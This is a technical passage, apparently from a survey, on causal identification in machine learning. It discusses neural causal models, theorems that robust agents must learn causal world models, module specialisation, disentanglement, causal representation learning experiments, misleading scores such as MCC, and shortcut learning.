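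Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, list three difficulties with their own approach: training becomes hard with many variables, raw data such as images do not come divided into causal variables, and researchers often cannot draw the full causal graph. They propose grouping detailed variables into coarser ones, for instance replacing carbohydrate, fat and protein with calories.

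*Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) extends the two-network procedure to scenes with varying numbers of objects, such as cars in traffic, by using one network for all objects of the same kind. In its tests, accuracy declined only where the effect was not identifiable.

### Being right and being warranted

The sodium calculation gives the right answer because its graph is correct, but we cannot tell this from the records. Suppose another analyst believes that there is no hidden confounder, and that vegetables affect blood pressure directly as well as through sodium. A model with this graph can reproduce the same records exactly. The effect is identifiable under this graph too, but it equals the observed rate among vegetable eaters, 0.375. Each analyst could train a pair of neural causal models and find that the two models agree, but the first analyst would report 0.469 and the second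 0.375.

More records would not show which graph is correct, because either graph can reproduce any table for these three variables. An experiment could, and so could reliable knowledge of how vegetables act on the body. Building a graph into a network can therefore justify a causal conclusion, but only to the extent that there are good reasons to believe the graph.

A network can also be right without identification, as with the guessed arrow in the coin example. With the true graph but no sodium data, training will stop at some answer between 0.211 and 0.648, which might happen to be the correct one, 0.469.

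A badly trained network can also give the wrong causal answer even when the effect is identifiable. Identification guarantees the right answer only if the network reproduces the observations perfectly, and real networks are trained imperfectly on limited data. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody fully understands how errors in fitting the observations affect the estimated effect.

A person who has to act may care more about usually being right than about proof. *Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) proposes a definition of identifiability that suits this need. The researcher chooses a prior (a probability distribution over possible causal models), a set of candidate estimators, an error tolerance ε and a permitted failure rate δ. A query counts as identifiable if some candidate comes within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when the true model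 is drawn from the prior. A computer then searches for such an estimator. The definition applies to small samples and to mixtures of observational and experimental data, where the classical theorems often give little guidance.

This definition is useful, but its guarantee is weaker than the classical one. For the diet records without sodium, always answering 0.43, the middle of the possible range, is never wrong by more than 0.22, so the effect counts as identifiable if we tolerate errors of that size. With a smaller tolerance, whether the effect counts as identifiable depends on the prior. Under a prior that makes strong hidden confounders rare, 0.375 could count as an acceptable answer, and the population in the example would then be one of the failures the definition permits. Bynum and colleagues state that their guarantee is conditional on the prior. The prior contains the causal assumptions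 that the classical approach would put in a graph.

### Wrong assumptions that data cannot expose

Researchers often choose between models by how well they fit, and this can make the causal answer worse. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) simulates a drug that lowers blood pressure. Another recorded variable affects the dose and shares an unobserved cause with blood pressure, so the analysis should adjust for it. A further variable is a common effect of unobserved causes of the dose and of blood pressure. Adjusting for a common effect creates a misleading association between its causes, so the analysis should leave this variable out.

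A regression on the dose and the right adjustment variable recovers the drug's true effect, which is to lower blood pressure. Regressions on the dose alone and on all the recorded variables both give the opposite effect, and the regression on all the variables has the best fit of the three. When van Aalst and colleagues built the result of that regression into a mechanistic model of the arteries, the model wrongly predicted that a higher dose would raise blood pressure.

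Expert knowledge can help, but van Aalst and colleagues warn that a wrong constraint can rule out the true structure without leaving any sign in the data. Training many models does not remove this risk if they all share the same wrong structure. They conclude that if well-fitting models disagree about a prediction, the data very probably leave it open, but if the models agree, that is only a weak reason to think the data settle it. They recommend varying the structure wherever it is in doubt, then running experiments for which the remaining models predict different results.

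Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this advice into an algorithm in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. They first show why it has to use interventions. Even when the direct causes of every variable are known, passive data may never include some combinations of those causes, and models that fit the data can then differ in what they predict for the missing combinations. The worst-case average error of any method that learns from observation alone is at least half the largest share of interventions on which two such models' predictions differ. More passive data will not lower this limit if passive observation can never produce the missing combinations.

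The algorithm starts from a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. It finds an intervention on which they disagree, carries it out on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It repeats this until no permitted intervention within a set resource limit can distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining one agrees with it on all permitted interventions within that limit, including untried ones, though their structures may still differ.

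Khanzadeh and colleagues used this to audit image classifiers. The images showed three coloured handwritten digits, and the ink colour correlated with the size of the number. Networks trained on 60,000 images made no errors on new images of the same kind, but when a single digit was edited, their answers differed from those implied by the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. The audit tested candidate explanations of what each network was responding to. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image, and its certificates held whenever the correct explanation was among the candidates.

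Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate account relied on, so none of the candidates was correct. If the interventions eliminate every candidate, the algorithm reports that none is correct. But sometimes a few wrong candidates survived, and the algorithm issued a void certificate. Khanzadeh and colleagues then tried twenty more randomly chosen interventions, which exposed 69% of the void certificates.

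## The case that capable agents must have learned a causal model

An agent with a wrong causal model should eventually make a bad decision under some intervention. An agent that decides well under every intervention therefore could not have a wrong causal model, whatever its architecture. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem of this kind. Richens and Everitt wanted to know whether a system must learn a causal model to adapt to new conditions, or whether other inductive biases could be enough. Their result applies to an ordinary transformer as much as to a network designed around a causal graph.

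### The robust-agents theorem

The agent sees some or none of the variables in its environment, then makes one decision. A known utility function scores the decision based on the state of the environment. In classification, for example, the decision is a label and the score depends on whether the label is right. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable expected score.

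The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any variable that goes on to affect the score. A diagnosis, for instance, does not change the disease.
- No single way of deciding is best in all conditions, so the agent cannot afford to ignore its environment.
- Somebody changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed, and the agent decides without retraining. The changes include every local intervention, which alters a variable by a rule that looks only at that variable's own value (fixing it, say, or flipping a bit). They also include every random mixture of local interventions.
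- After every such change, the agent's regret is at most δ.

The agent is told what has changed. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs to handle known changes is also needed to handle unknown ones.

When δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly influences the score, including variables the agent never sees. When δ is small, they determine an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack the arrows for weak effects. These results hold except in a set of cases with measure zero, such as when a variable changes how widely a payoff varies but never its average. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions after any of these changes.

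### Reading a causal model off an agent's bets

In the two coin worlds described earlier, either X is the fair coin and Y is its noisy copy, or Y is the fair coin and X is the copy. Suppose an agent bets on the value of Y without seeing either variable. A correct bet on 1 earns two points, a correct bet on 0 earns one, and a wrong bet earns nothing, so the agent should bet on 1 whenever the chance that Y is 1 exceeds a third.

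An examiner who does not know which world this is announces a change: with probability q the examiner will set X to 1, and otherwise will set Y to 0. When q is 0, the agent bets on 0. When q is 1, it bets on 1. Somewhere in between it switches, and at that point

q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/3.

An optimal agent switches at q = 4/9 if X causes Y and at q = 2/3 if Y causes X. An examiner who sees a switch at 4/9 can divide 1/3 by 4/9 to get 3/4, the effect that no amount of passive data could determine. A similar series of bets with X set to 0 gives 1/4 if X causes Y and 1/2 if Y causes X. In the first case, X affects Y because 3/4 and 1/4 differ. In the second case, both figures are 1/2, so X does not affect Y. The examiner still would not learn that Y causes X, because X has no influence on the score in that case.

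For longer causal chains, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the score and work back one cause at a time. They tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and recovered approximate causal models from the agents' imperfect decisions.

In the coin example, an agent with some regret may switch bets early or late, because the two bets are worth almost the same near the switching point. If it may lose up to 0.1 points a bet, the examiner's estimate in the first world can be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.83, which still rules out 1/2. If it may lose up to a third of a point, one set of choices satisfies the regret bound in both worlds for every mixture of local interventions, so the examiner can no longer tell from the bets whether X affects Y. That is a large loss in this game, where the best bet can be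 worth as little as two-thirds of a point.

### Where the knowledge has to come from

The theorem is an identification result that uses the agent's decisions as data. It is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because good decisions under interventions contain information that passive observations lack.

Suppose that a label causes the features a classifier sees, and that the training data are passive observations of both. Richens and Everitt conclude that, without further assumptions, no training method can guarantee a classifier that copes with interventions on both the label and the features, because its decisions would reveal a causal arrow that the data do not determine. Unlabelled examples from the changed environments could help, because a change to the label also changes the features. So even on the competence view, a training method can reliably produce robust agents only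 if its data and assumptions are enough to identify the causal model.

A single agent can still succeed by luck if its network contains a guessed causal arrow that happens to be right. The examiner would correctly extract a causal model from the agent's choices, though the network arguably did not learn that model.

### Agents that pursue long goals

Most agents act many times, and their actions change the state of their environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must know to reach many different goals in one fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. From a given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability.

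A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ with

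|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent achieves half the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 101, we can thus recover the probability of a fifty-fifty transition from it to within 0.1. Halving that error takes goals of depth 401. For a rare transition with a true probability of 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned whether the transition ever happens.

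The extraction again relies on finding where the agent's choice switches. The examiner asks the agent to return to a state ten times and take the same action each time. At the start, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes, either that at most r of the ten attempts lead to a chosen next state or that more than r do. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more" when r is 2 and on "at most" when r is 3, from which the examiner can infer that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts narrow the range.

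The result fails for an agent that optimizes only the next step. Such an agent has to identify the action most likely to work, but doesn't have to estimate how likely it is to work. If one action opens a door 90% of the time and another 20%, the agent picks the first, and it would still do so if the first worked only half the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect next-step choices do not narrow the range of possible values for any individual transition probability.

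The extraction also produced fairly accurate models from agents that did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the extracted models. The models' average error still shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average regret stayed within 4%.

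### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that extraction also works for agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 may reveal nothing, because tossing a coin to choose a side of an either-or goal always achieves at least half the best success rate. For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between only two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

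Cifuentes extends the result to agents that cannot fully observe the state of their environment, but calls this extension counterintuitive. It holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach a goal without noticing. With no time limit, it does as well as possible by moving at random after its first move, so only that first move reflects its knowledge. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the transition probabilities.

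Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states differently, using bets on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the agent should think the observation more likely than not. Offering the agent a choice between that bet and a lottery with known odds, and varying the odds, reveals the probability itself. Nayebi also proves that if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite, confident bets, an agent that stores them as the same memory must lose on at least one of those bets.

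This is one of several selection theorems, which let us infer something about an agent's internal organisation from its performance. Another, about modularity, shows that if the tasks come in separate blocks, the agent's memory must preserve the distinctions that each block requires. This is a weaker property than having separate modules, as in Goyal and Bengio's programme, because a single tangled network could preserve all those distinctions.

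The robust-agents theorem also doesn't need the assumption that decisions leave the environment unchanged. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to agents whose actions affect the environment, such as a factory robot that moves about and transforms products.

### Which causal questions remain open

A transition model gives the results of the agent's own actions if choosing an action counts as an intervention, but it may not give the causal relations between parts of the state. For example, an environment might draw a new pair X and Y at every step by one of the two coin mechanisms, with no action that sets X alone. Both mechanisms produce the same transition probabilities, so an agent could pursue every goal perfectly without knowing whether setting X would change Y. Richens and colleagues note this limit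 and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

Knowing the effects of every action is not enough to answer counterfactual questions. Nayebi gives two models that predict the same effects for every action but differ on counterfactuals. To illustrate them with a lamp, suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 and a fair coin also shows 0 or 1. In the first model, the coin alone decides whether the lamp lights. In the second, the lamp lights if the choice differs from the coin. Either choice lights the lamp half the time in both models. Now suppose the agent chose 0 and the lamp lit. Had the agent chosen 1, the lamp would still have lit in the first model but not in the second. Perfect performance on Nayebi's tasks does not show which model is true.

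### How much competence has to be shown

No ordinary benchmark can establish the premise of the robust-agents theorem. Ten yes-or-no variables allow over a million local interventions, since an examiner can leave each variable alone, flip it, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. The premise also covers every mixture of these interventions. A system could also pass any fixed test by memorising the right answers.

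Defenders of the inference reply that it does not require a perfect agent, because approximate competence yields an approximate model. Both theorems come with error bounds, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model. The proof of the 2025 theorem uses only a small fraction of the possible goals. Nayebi replaces the worst case with an average over a set of either-or goals that covers every transition equally. For one choice of the constants in that result, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most about 1.73/√n + 1.5d, plus a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of attempts per goal and d is the average regret. With 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the bound is about 0.05. Longer goals shrink the first term but do not reduce the error due to regret.

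This is a good answer to the complaint that real agents make mistakes, but a weaker answer to the complaint that tests are incomplete, because each bound assumes low regret across a specified family of tasks. If the examiner in the coin game changes only Y and never X, an agent can bet perfectly in every round, and its bets will be the same in both worlds. Even a million more rounds of that kind would give no evidence about what X does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives a related limit: even if a world model guides an agent, the agent's past behaviour only sets bounds on what it will do in a new environment.

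Even a perfect score on a narrow task is weak evidence that an agent has learned a causal model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward carries n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full transition model has 1,900 independent probabilities. The case for a causal model is strong when an agent has done well across deliberately varied interventions.

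Even where the premise holds, the agent may not use the model that an examiner extracts from it. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects to the term "world model" for this reason. An economist can likewise fit a utility function to a person's consistent bets even if the person never calculated one. Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit on their theorem, which proves that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

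## Whether the learned parts match the real causes

Goyal and colleagues hoped that each module of their network would model one of the processes that produced the data. To check whether modules do this, researchers need data generated by known rules or causes.

### Whether modules specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on such data. In the simplest version, each example contains two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c that names one of R rules. The correct answer is

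y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own coefficients α and β. In other versions the rules act on sequences. R ranged from 2 to 32, and every modular network had exactly as many modules as there were rules. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single network with no modules
- a modular network that learned what each module should do and when to use it, with access to both the numbers and the label
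- a modular network that chose between its modules from the label alone, so that the numbers could not distract it
- a modular network in which the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand

They measured two ways in which modules can fail to match the rules. Collapse means that some modules go largely unused. If p(m) is the share of the work that module m does, collapse for the least-used module is 1 − R × (the smallest p(m)). Poor specialisation means that knowing which module is active says little about which rule applies. One measure of it is 1 − I/log R, where I is the mutual information between modules and rules. Both measures are 0 for a perfect match. With four equally common rules, they work out as follows:

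| How four modules divide the work | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| One rule each | 0 | 0 |
| All share every rule equally | 0 | 1 |
| One is idle and another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

The hand-assigned network usually performed best on both familiar data and changed data, such as larger inputs or sequences of a different length. It also learned faster. Its advantage was largest when there were many rules. The modular networks that had to learn how to divide the work among their modules usually beat the single network, but often only by a small margin. With few rules, the single network did about as well or sometimes better.

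These modular networks specialised more than a random assignment would, but far less than the hand-assigned network. Collapse and lack of specialisation both worsened as the number of rules grew. Choosing modules from the label alone helped only a little.

The modular networks could have represented the perfect division of labour, so the problem was in training. A module with a small early lead is likely used more and therefore trained more. Mittal and colleagues suggest remedies such as a penalty for uneven use of the modules. They did not tune the training settings for each network, so better results may have been possible. Still, their modular networks outperformed the single network even though the modules did not match the rules. Such improvements, including those Goyal and colleagues reported, are therefore weak evidence of a match.

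Restricting the connections between modules does not guarantee specialisation either. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two sub-networks of 100 units and showed each one a different handwritten digit. The whole network had to name the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. To solve this task, each sub-network could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

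There were 10,000 possible connections in each direction. On two of the three measures that Béna and Goodman used, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of these were present. With about 18% present, the network still looked clearly modular on a standard measure of its wiring, but the sub-networks could show little or no specialisation. This was one small task, and other designs may behave differently, but it does show that a diagram of an architecture is a poor guide to what its parts compute.

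### Why raw data do not separate the factors

Mittal and colleagues gave their networks the right variables and even a label for the rule. A learner that gets only images also has to recover the latent variables, which are the unobserved quantities behind the raw data. In a disentangled representation, each learned variable tracks one latent variable.

Suppose that pictures of a ball differ only in brightness, z₁, and in the size of the ball, z₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

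u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both u and v have variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is 0. Jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

Let g be the process that turns brightness (z₁) and size (z₂) into a picture. A rival model can draw u and v at random, compute z₁ = (u − v)/√2 and z₂ = (u + v)/√2, and then apply g. It will produce the same pictures with the same frequencies as the original model, so no number of pictures can distinguish the two models. But raising u by 1 raises both brightness and the ball's size by 0.71, so someone who took u for brightness and adjusted it would also change the size.

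*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the distribution of the data stays the same. The factors need not be Gaussian. For example, we can stretch uniform variables into Gaussian ones, rotate them and then reverse the stretching.

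As with the two coin models, both candidates fit the data equally well, so choosing between them requires an assumption. Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs an inductive bias towards particular solutions, and that the data must come from a process that suits this bias. They leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice, since real data may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

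"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" (2019) describes an experiment with more than 12,000 trained models, covering six methods and seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to affect disentanglement, meaning how well a model separates the factors behind the images, more than the choice of method did. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true factors to compare against, which are not available for real photographs.

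### How extra information helps

Suppose we also have pictures taken under an unsteady lamp, which raises the variance of brightness from 1 to 4 but does not affect size. In these pictures, u and v both have variance 2.5, and their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so their correlation is −0.6. Brightness and size are still independent. If a learner can assume that the true factors are independent under both lamps, it can therefore reject u and v as the true factors.

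For a rotation by angle θ, the covariance under the new lamp is −3 sin θ cos θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees. Rotating by 90 degrees gives u = z₂ and v = −z₁, which are the original factors swapped, with one sign reversed.

Researchers describe this remaining ambiguity by saying that a model identifies factors "up to permutation and rescaling". *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an electrical circuit that has temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. A model that returns 2T, −R, 0.5I and 3V has identified all four quantities, but a model that mixes all four in every output has not, even if somebody could calculate the original values from those outputs.

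The ambiguity is usually harmless. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes a robot with a red block and a blue block on a table. Two models can store the blocks in opposite slots and still make identical predictions and decisions, as long as each model's actions refer to the right slots.

The lamp calculation rules out only rotations. A learner may also have to exclude curved mixtures of the factors, which takes more information or stronger assumptions. Causal representation learning is the field that tries to recover causal variables from raw data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) groups its methods into three families, which get the extra information from different sources. The first uses data from several environments in which somebody has intervened on the causes. The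 second uses several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading that share only some causes, and the third uses how the causes change over time.

### Learning causes from known actions

A robot that records its own actions has a further source of information. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures, a kind of world model. Such a model encodes each observation as a short list of numbers, z, and predicts the next list from the current one and the action a, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel.

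Accurate prediction is not enough, since a model that encodes every image as the same list can predict the next list perfectly. Liu and colleagues therefore train the model to minimise

−E[log p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] − λH(z_t)

The first term rewards accurate prediction. The second rewards lists that vary a lot and so keep information about the scene. Here H is entropy and λ is a weight.

They assume that each hidden variable depends on earlier variables, the action and its own independent noise. Their theorem states that the best possible encoder recovers all the hidden variables, up to their order and a reversible change of scale for each, if two further conditions hold. The observations must contain enough information to recover the whole hidden state, and the actions must change the mechanisms in sufficiently different ways.

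The second condition requires at least 2d + 1 suitable actions for d hidden variables, so five hidden variables require at least eleven. The proof uses the slope and curvature of each variable's log-probability, which makes 2d quantities. The actions must change these quantities in 2d independent ways relative to a baseline action. As with the unsteady lamp, a mixture of variables that looks acceptable under one action shows up as a mixture under others.

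Simulation results were consistent with the theorem. Liu and colleagues measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned variable with one true variable and averages the strength of the correlations, with 1 as a perfect score. MCC rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they removed more observations, which left the hidden state no longer fully recoverable. Recovering the causal graph was harder than recovering the variables. The score for finding the right arrows, which balances missed arrows against false ones, reached only about 0.70 when MCC was about 0.96.

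On one visual control task, a separate network could reconstruct the true state of the environment from a rival world model's variables, explaining 98.9% of the variance, so the model had kept nearly all the information. But the model's MCC was only 0.485, as we would expect if it retained the causes but mixed them together.

The theorem also treats the actions as inputs from outside the system. Kori and Russo point out that a prediction given an action describes the effect of an intervention only if no hidden confounder affects both the action and the outcome. For example, a model trained on recordings of human drivers, who brake when they see hazards that the camera misses, may learn that braking predicts collisions.

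Widely used world models can fail to model the dynamics of much simpler tasks faithfully. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm. They call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. It must keep all the information about the state, and predicting forwards in its own variables must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding the new observation. They conclude that none of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

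TD-MPC2 could still get high rewards from pixels. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that had learned which actions led to high rewards and planned with the learned dynamics alone, its rewards on the pendulum and the cart dropped sharply. This does not contradict the theorems about capable agents, which apply only to agents that succeed across many goals or interventions.

### The optical experiment

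Simulated data often satisfy a method's assumptions by design, so Gamella and colleagues tested methods on a real system, a light tunnel in which a lamp shines through two polarising filters towards a camera. The experimenters set the five causes, which are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so they knew the true values. An ordinary network trained with those values could recover the causes from new images, which shows that the images contained enough information.

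Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of the three families. They also tested each one on a simplified version of the experiment, in which a noiseless simulator replaced the tunnel.

| Information the method uses | Real tunnel | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions on each cause | Failed | Mostly succeeded |
| Several views | Recovered colours but not angles | About the same |
| Changes over time, with known interventions | Failed | Failed |

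The method that uses interventions received 60,000 images and had an MCC of 0.89 on the simulator but only 0.29 on the tunnel. On the tunnel, it also produced very different causal graphs from five random starting points. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image, but a real lamp flickers and a real camera adds noise. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to this assumption because the simulator differed from the tunnel mainly in having no noise.

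The method that uses several views could not recover the filter angles, even when one of its views was a sensor that measured an angle almost directly. It had learned to use the sensor data, but not to find the matching information in the image. The method that uses changes over time did badly on both versions, and Gamella and colleagues could not establish why.

The experimenters searched over many training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods. They also checked their setup on the kinds of data used in the original papers, so a simple programming error is unlikely. But they generated the causal relations between the five inputs themselves, so the experiment tests whether the methods work with a real camera and real sensors, not whether the methods' assumptions about causal relations hold in nature.

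### Misleading scores

The scores in such experiments can also be misleading. Suppose two learned variables are mixtures of two true causes, 3z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ + 3z₂. If the causes are independent and have equal variance, the MCC is 3/√13, or 0.83. If the causes instead have a correlation of 0.9, the same mixtures score 0.98. The score rises because each mixture is now closely correlated with both causes, even though the model separates them no better.

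Joshi and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect and show that it can push the score of a mixed representation close to 1. They also find that MCC can be high for variables that contain no information. In one test, the learned variables were pure noise, with half as many variables as samples, and the score was 0.83. With so few samples, some noise variables correlate with the causes by chance, and the scoring procedure picks the best matches.

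They consider MCC unreliable when there is more than about one learned variable for every ten samples. Examining 4,096 internal values of a language model on a few hundred texts far exceeds that limit. MCC can also be a perfect 1 for a model that has recovered one cause out of ten and dropped the rest, because it covers only the causes that can be paired with a learned variable.

Other common scores have different weaknesses. R² here measures how well a simple predictor reconstructs the true causes from all the learned variables together. Correlated causes and noise variables did not inflate it in these tests, but it cannot distinguish a representation that separates the causes from one that mixes them. A third score, DCI, can be close to zero for a representation that mixes the causes but loses no information about them. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score that pure noise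 would get on the same data.

The representations in these tests were constructed by hand, so the results show how the scores can go wrong but not how many published findings are wrong. The causes in the light tunnel were correlated, so some of the 0.89 score on the simulator may come from learned parts that mix several causes. Correlation alone does not guarantee a high score, though, since the method scored 0.29 on the real images, whose causes had the same distribution.

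### Whether the theorems are at fault

None of these failures refutes a theorem. Under each theorem, the result matches the true causes if certain assumptions hold and training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data. A failed experiment means that an assumption was false, there was too little data, or training stopped short of the best solution. Gamella and colleagues also make this distinction, describing the theory as already quite advanced in many respects and calling for more effort to make the methods work reliably.

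That diagnosis seems to fit the modular networks too, since a perfect match was possible but training did not find it. Better training might solve such problems, but it would not help when an assumption is false, as it was for the noisy camera. In that case, researchers would need a less noisy camera, or a theorem and a method that allow for noise.

Someone with a trained model can therefore rely on the theorem only if they have evidence that its assumptions hold for their data and that training came close to the best solution.

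### Identified variables, wrong predictions

Even a method that works perfectly can produce a model that makes wrong predictions about some actions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) gives an example with two hidden variables, A and B, which we can think of as hormone levels. Each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit.

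A researcher sees only scrambled measurements of the two hormones, taken without treatment and under each of two drugs. Drug 1 raises the average of A to 1, which raises the average of B to ½. Drug 2 makes B vary around 1, independently of A. By an earlier theorem, these data identify both variables and the arrow from A to B, up to permutation and rescaling.

A third drug also raises the average of A to 1, with the same spread as under drug 1. If the researcher treats it as an intervention on A, the model predicts an average of ½ for B. The actual average is 1, because drug 3 also acts on B directly.

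A researcher can defend the model by arguing that drug 3 did not intervene on A alone, but this needs evidence that does not depend on whether the prediction came true. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we count an action as an intervention only when its results agree with the model, no experiment can refute a model that fits the passive observations. In the two-coin example, the model with the wrong arrow would pass every test.

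The identification theorem covers only the treatments in the data, so its guarantee does not extend to drug 3. To extend it, the researcher needs an assumption about every action someone might take. For example, if every available drug acts directly on only one hormone, the identified model also predicts the effects of untested drugs correctly. Knowledge of how the drugs work could support that assumption.

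## How shortcuts get past a causal design

An image classifier trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise each image's hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases than others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many such cases. In each, the network relied on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't part of the mechanism of interest.

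In a simple example, a network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No test on images like the training images can distinguish these rules from one based on shape.

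D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on such tests but behave differently when deployed. This is close to a failure of identification, but the models disagree about predictions in new conditions, and those predictions need not be about causes.

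The right architecture can block a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which treats all positions alike, could not have used location in this way. But it could still have counted white pixels.

### Why networks learn the easy cue first

Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, each example's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the network's score in favour of the correct answer. This factor is 0.5 when m is 0 and 0.018 when m is 4, about 28 times smaller.

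Suppose colour and shape both always match the label, and the network adds up a weighted score for each. If the colour signal is ten times larger, its weight grows ten times as fast, and each unit of weight adds ten times as much to the score. Colour's contribution therefore grows 100 times as fast as shape's. By the time the total score reaches 4, colour contributes 3.96 and shape 0.04, and little error remains to increase shape's weight.

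*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a small shift in the points made a straight boundary possible, the network used only their horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this.

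The same thing happens with images. Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), joined handwritten digits to photographs, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph made no difference. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did the same.

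A network may still have learned something about a cue that it does not use in its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on this task and found that these components generally detect the photograph.

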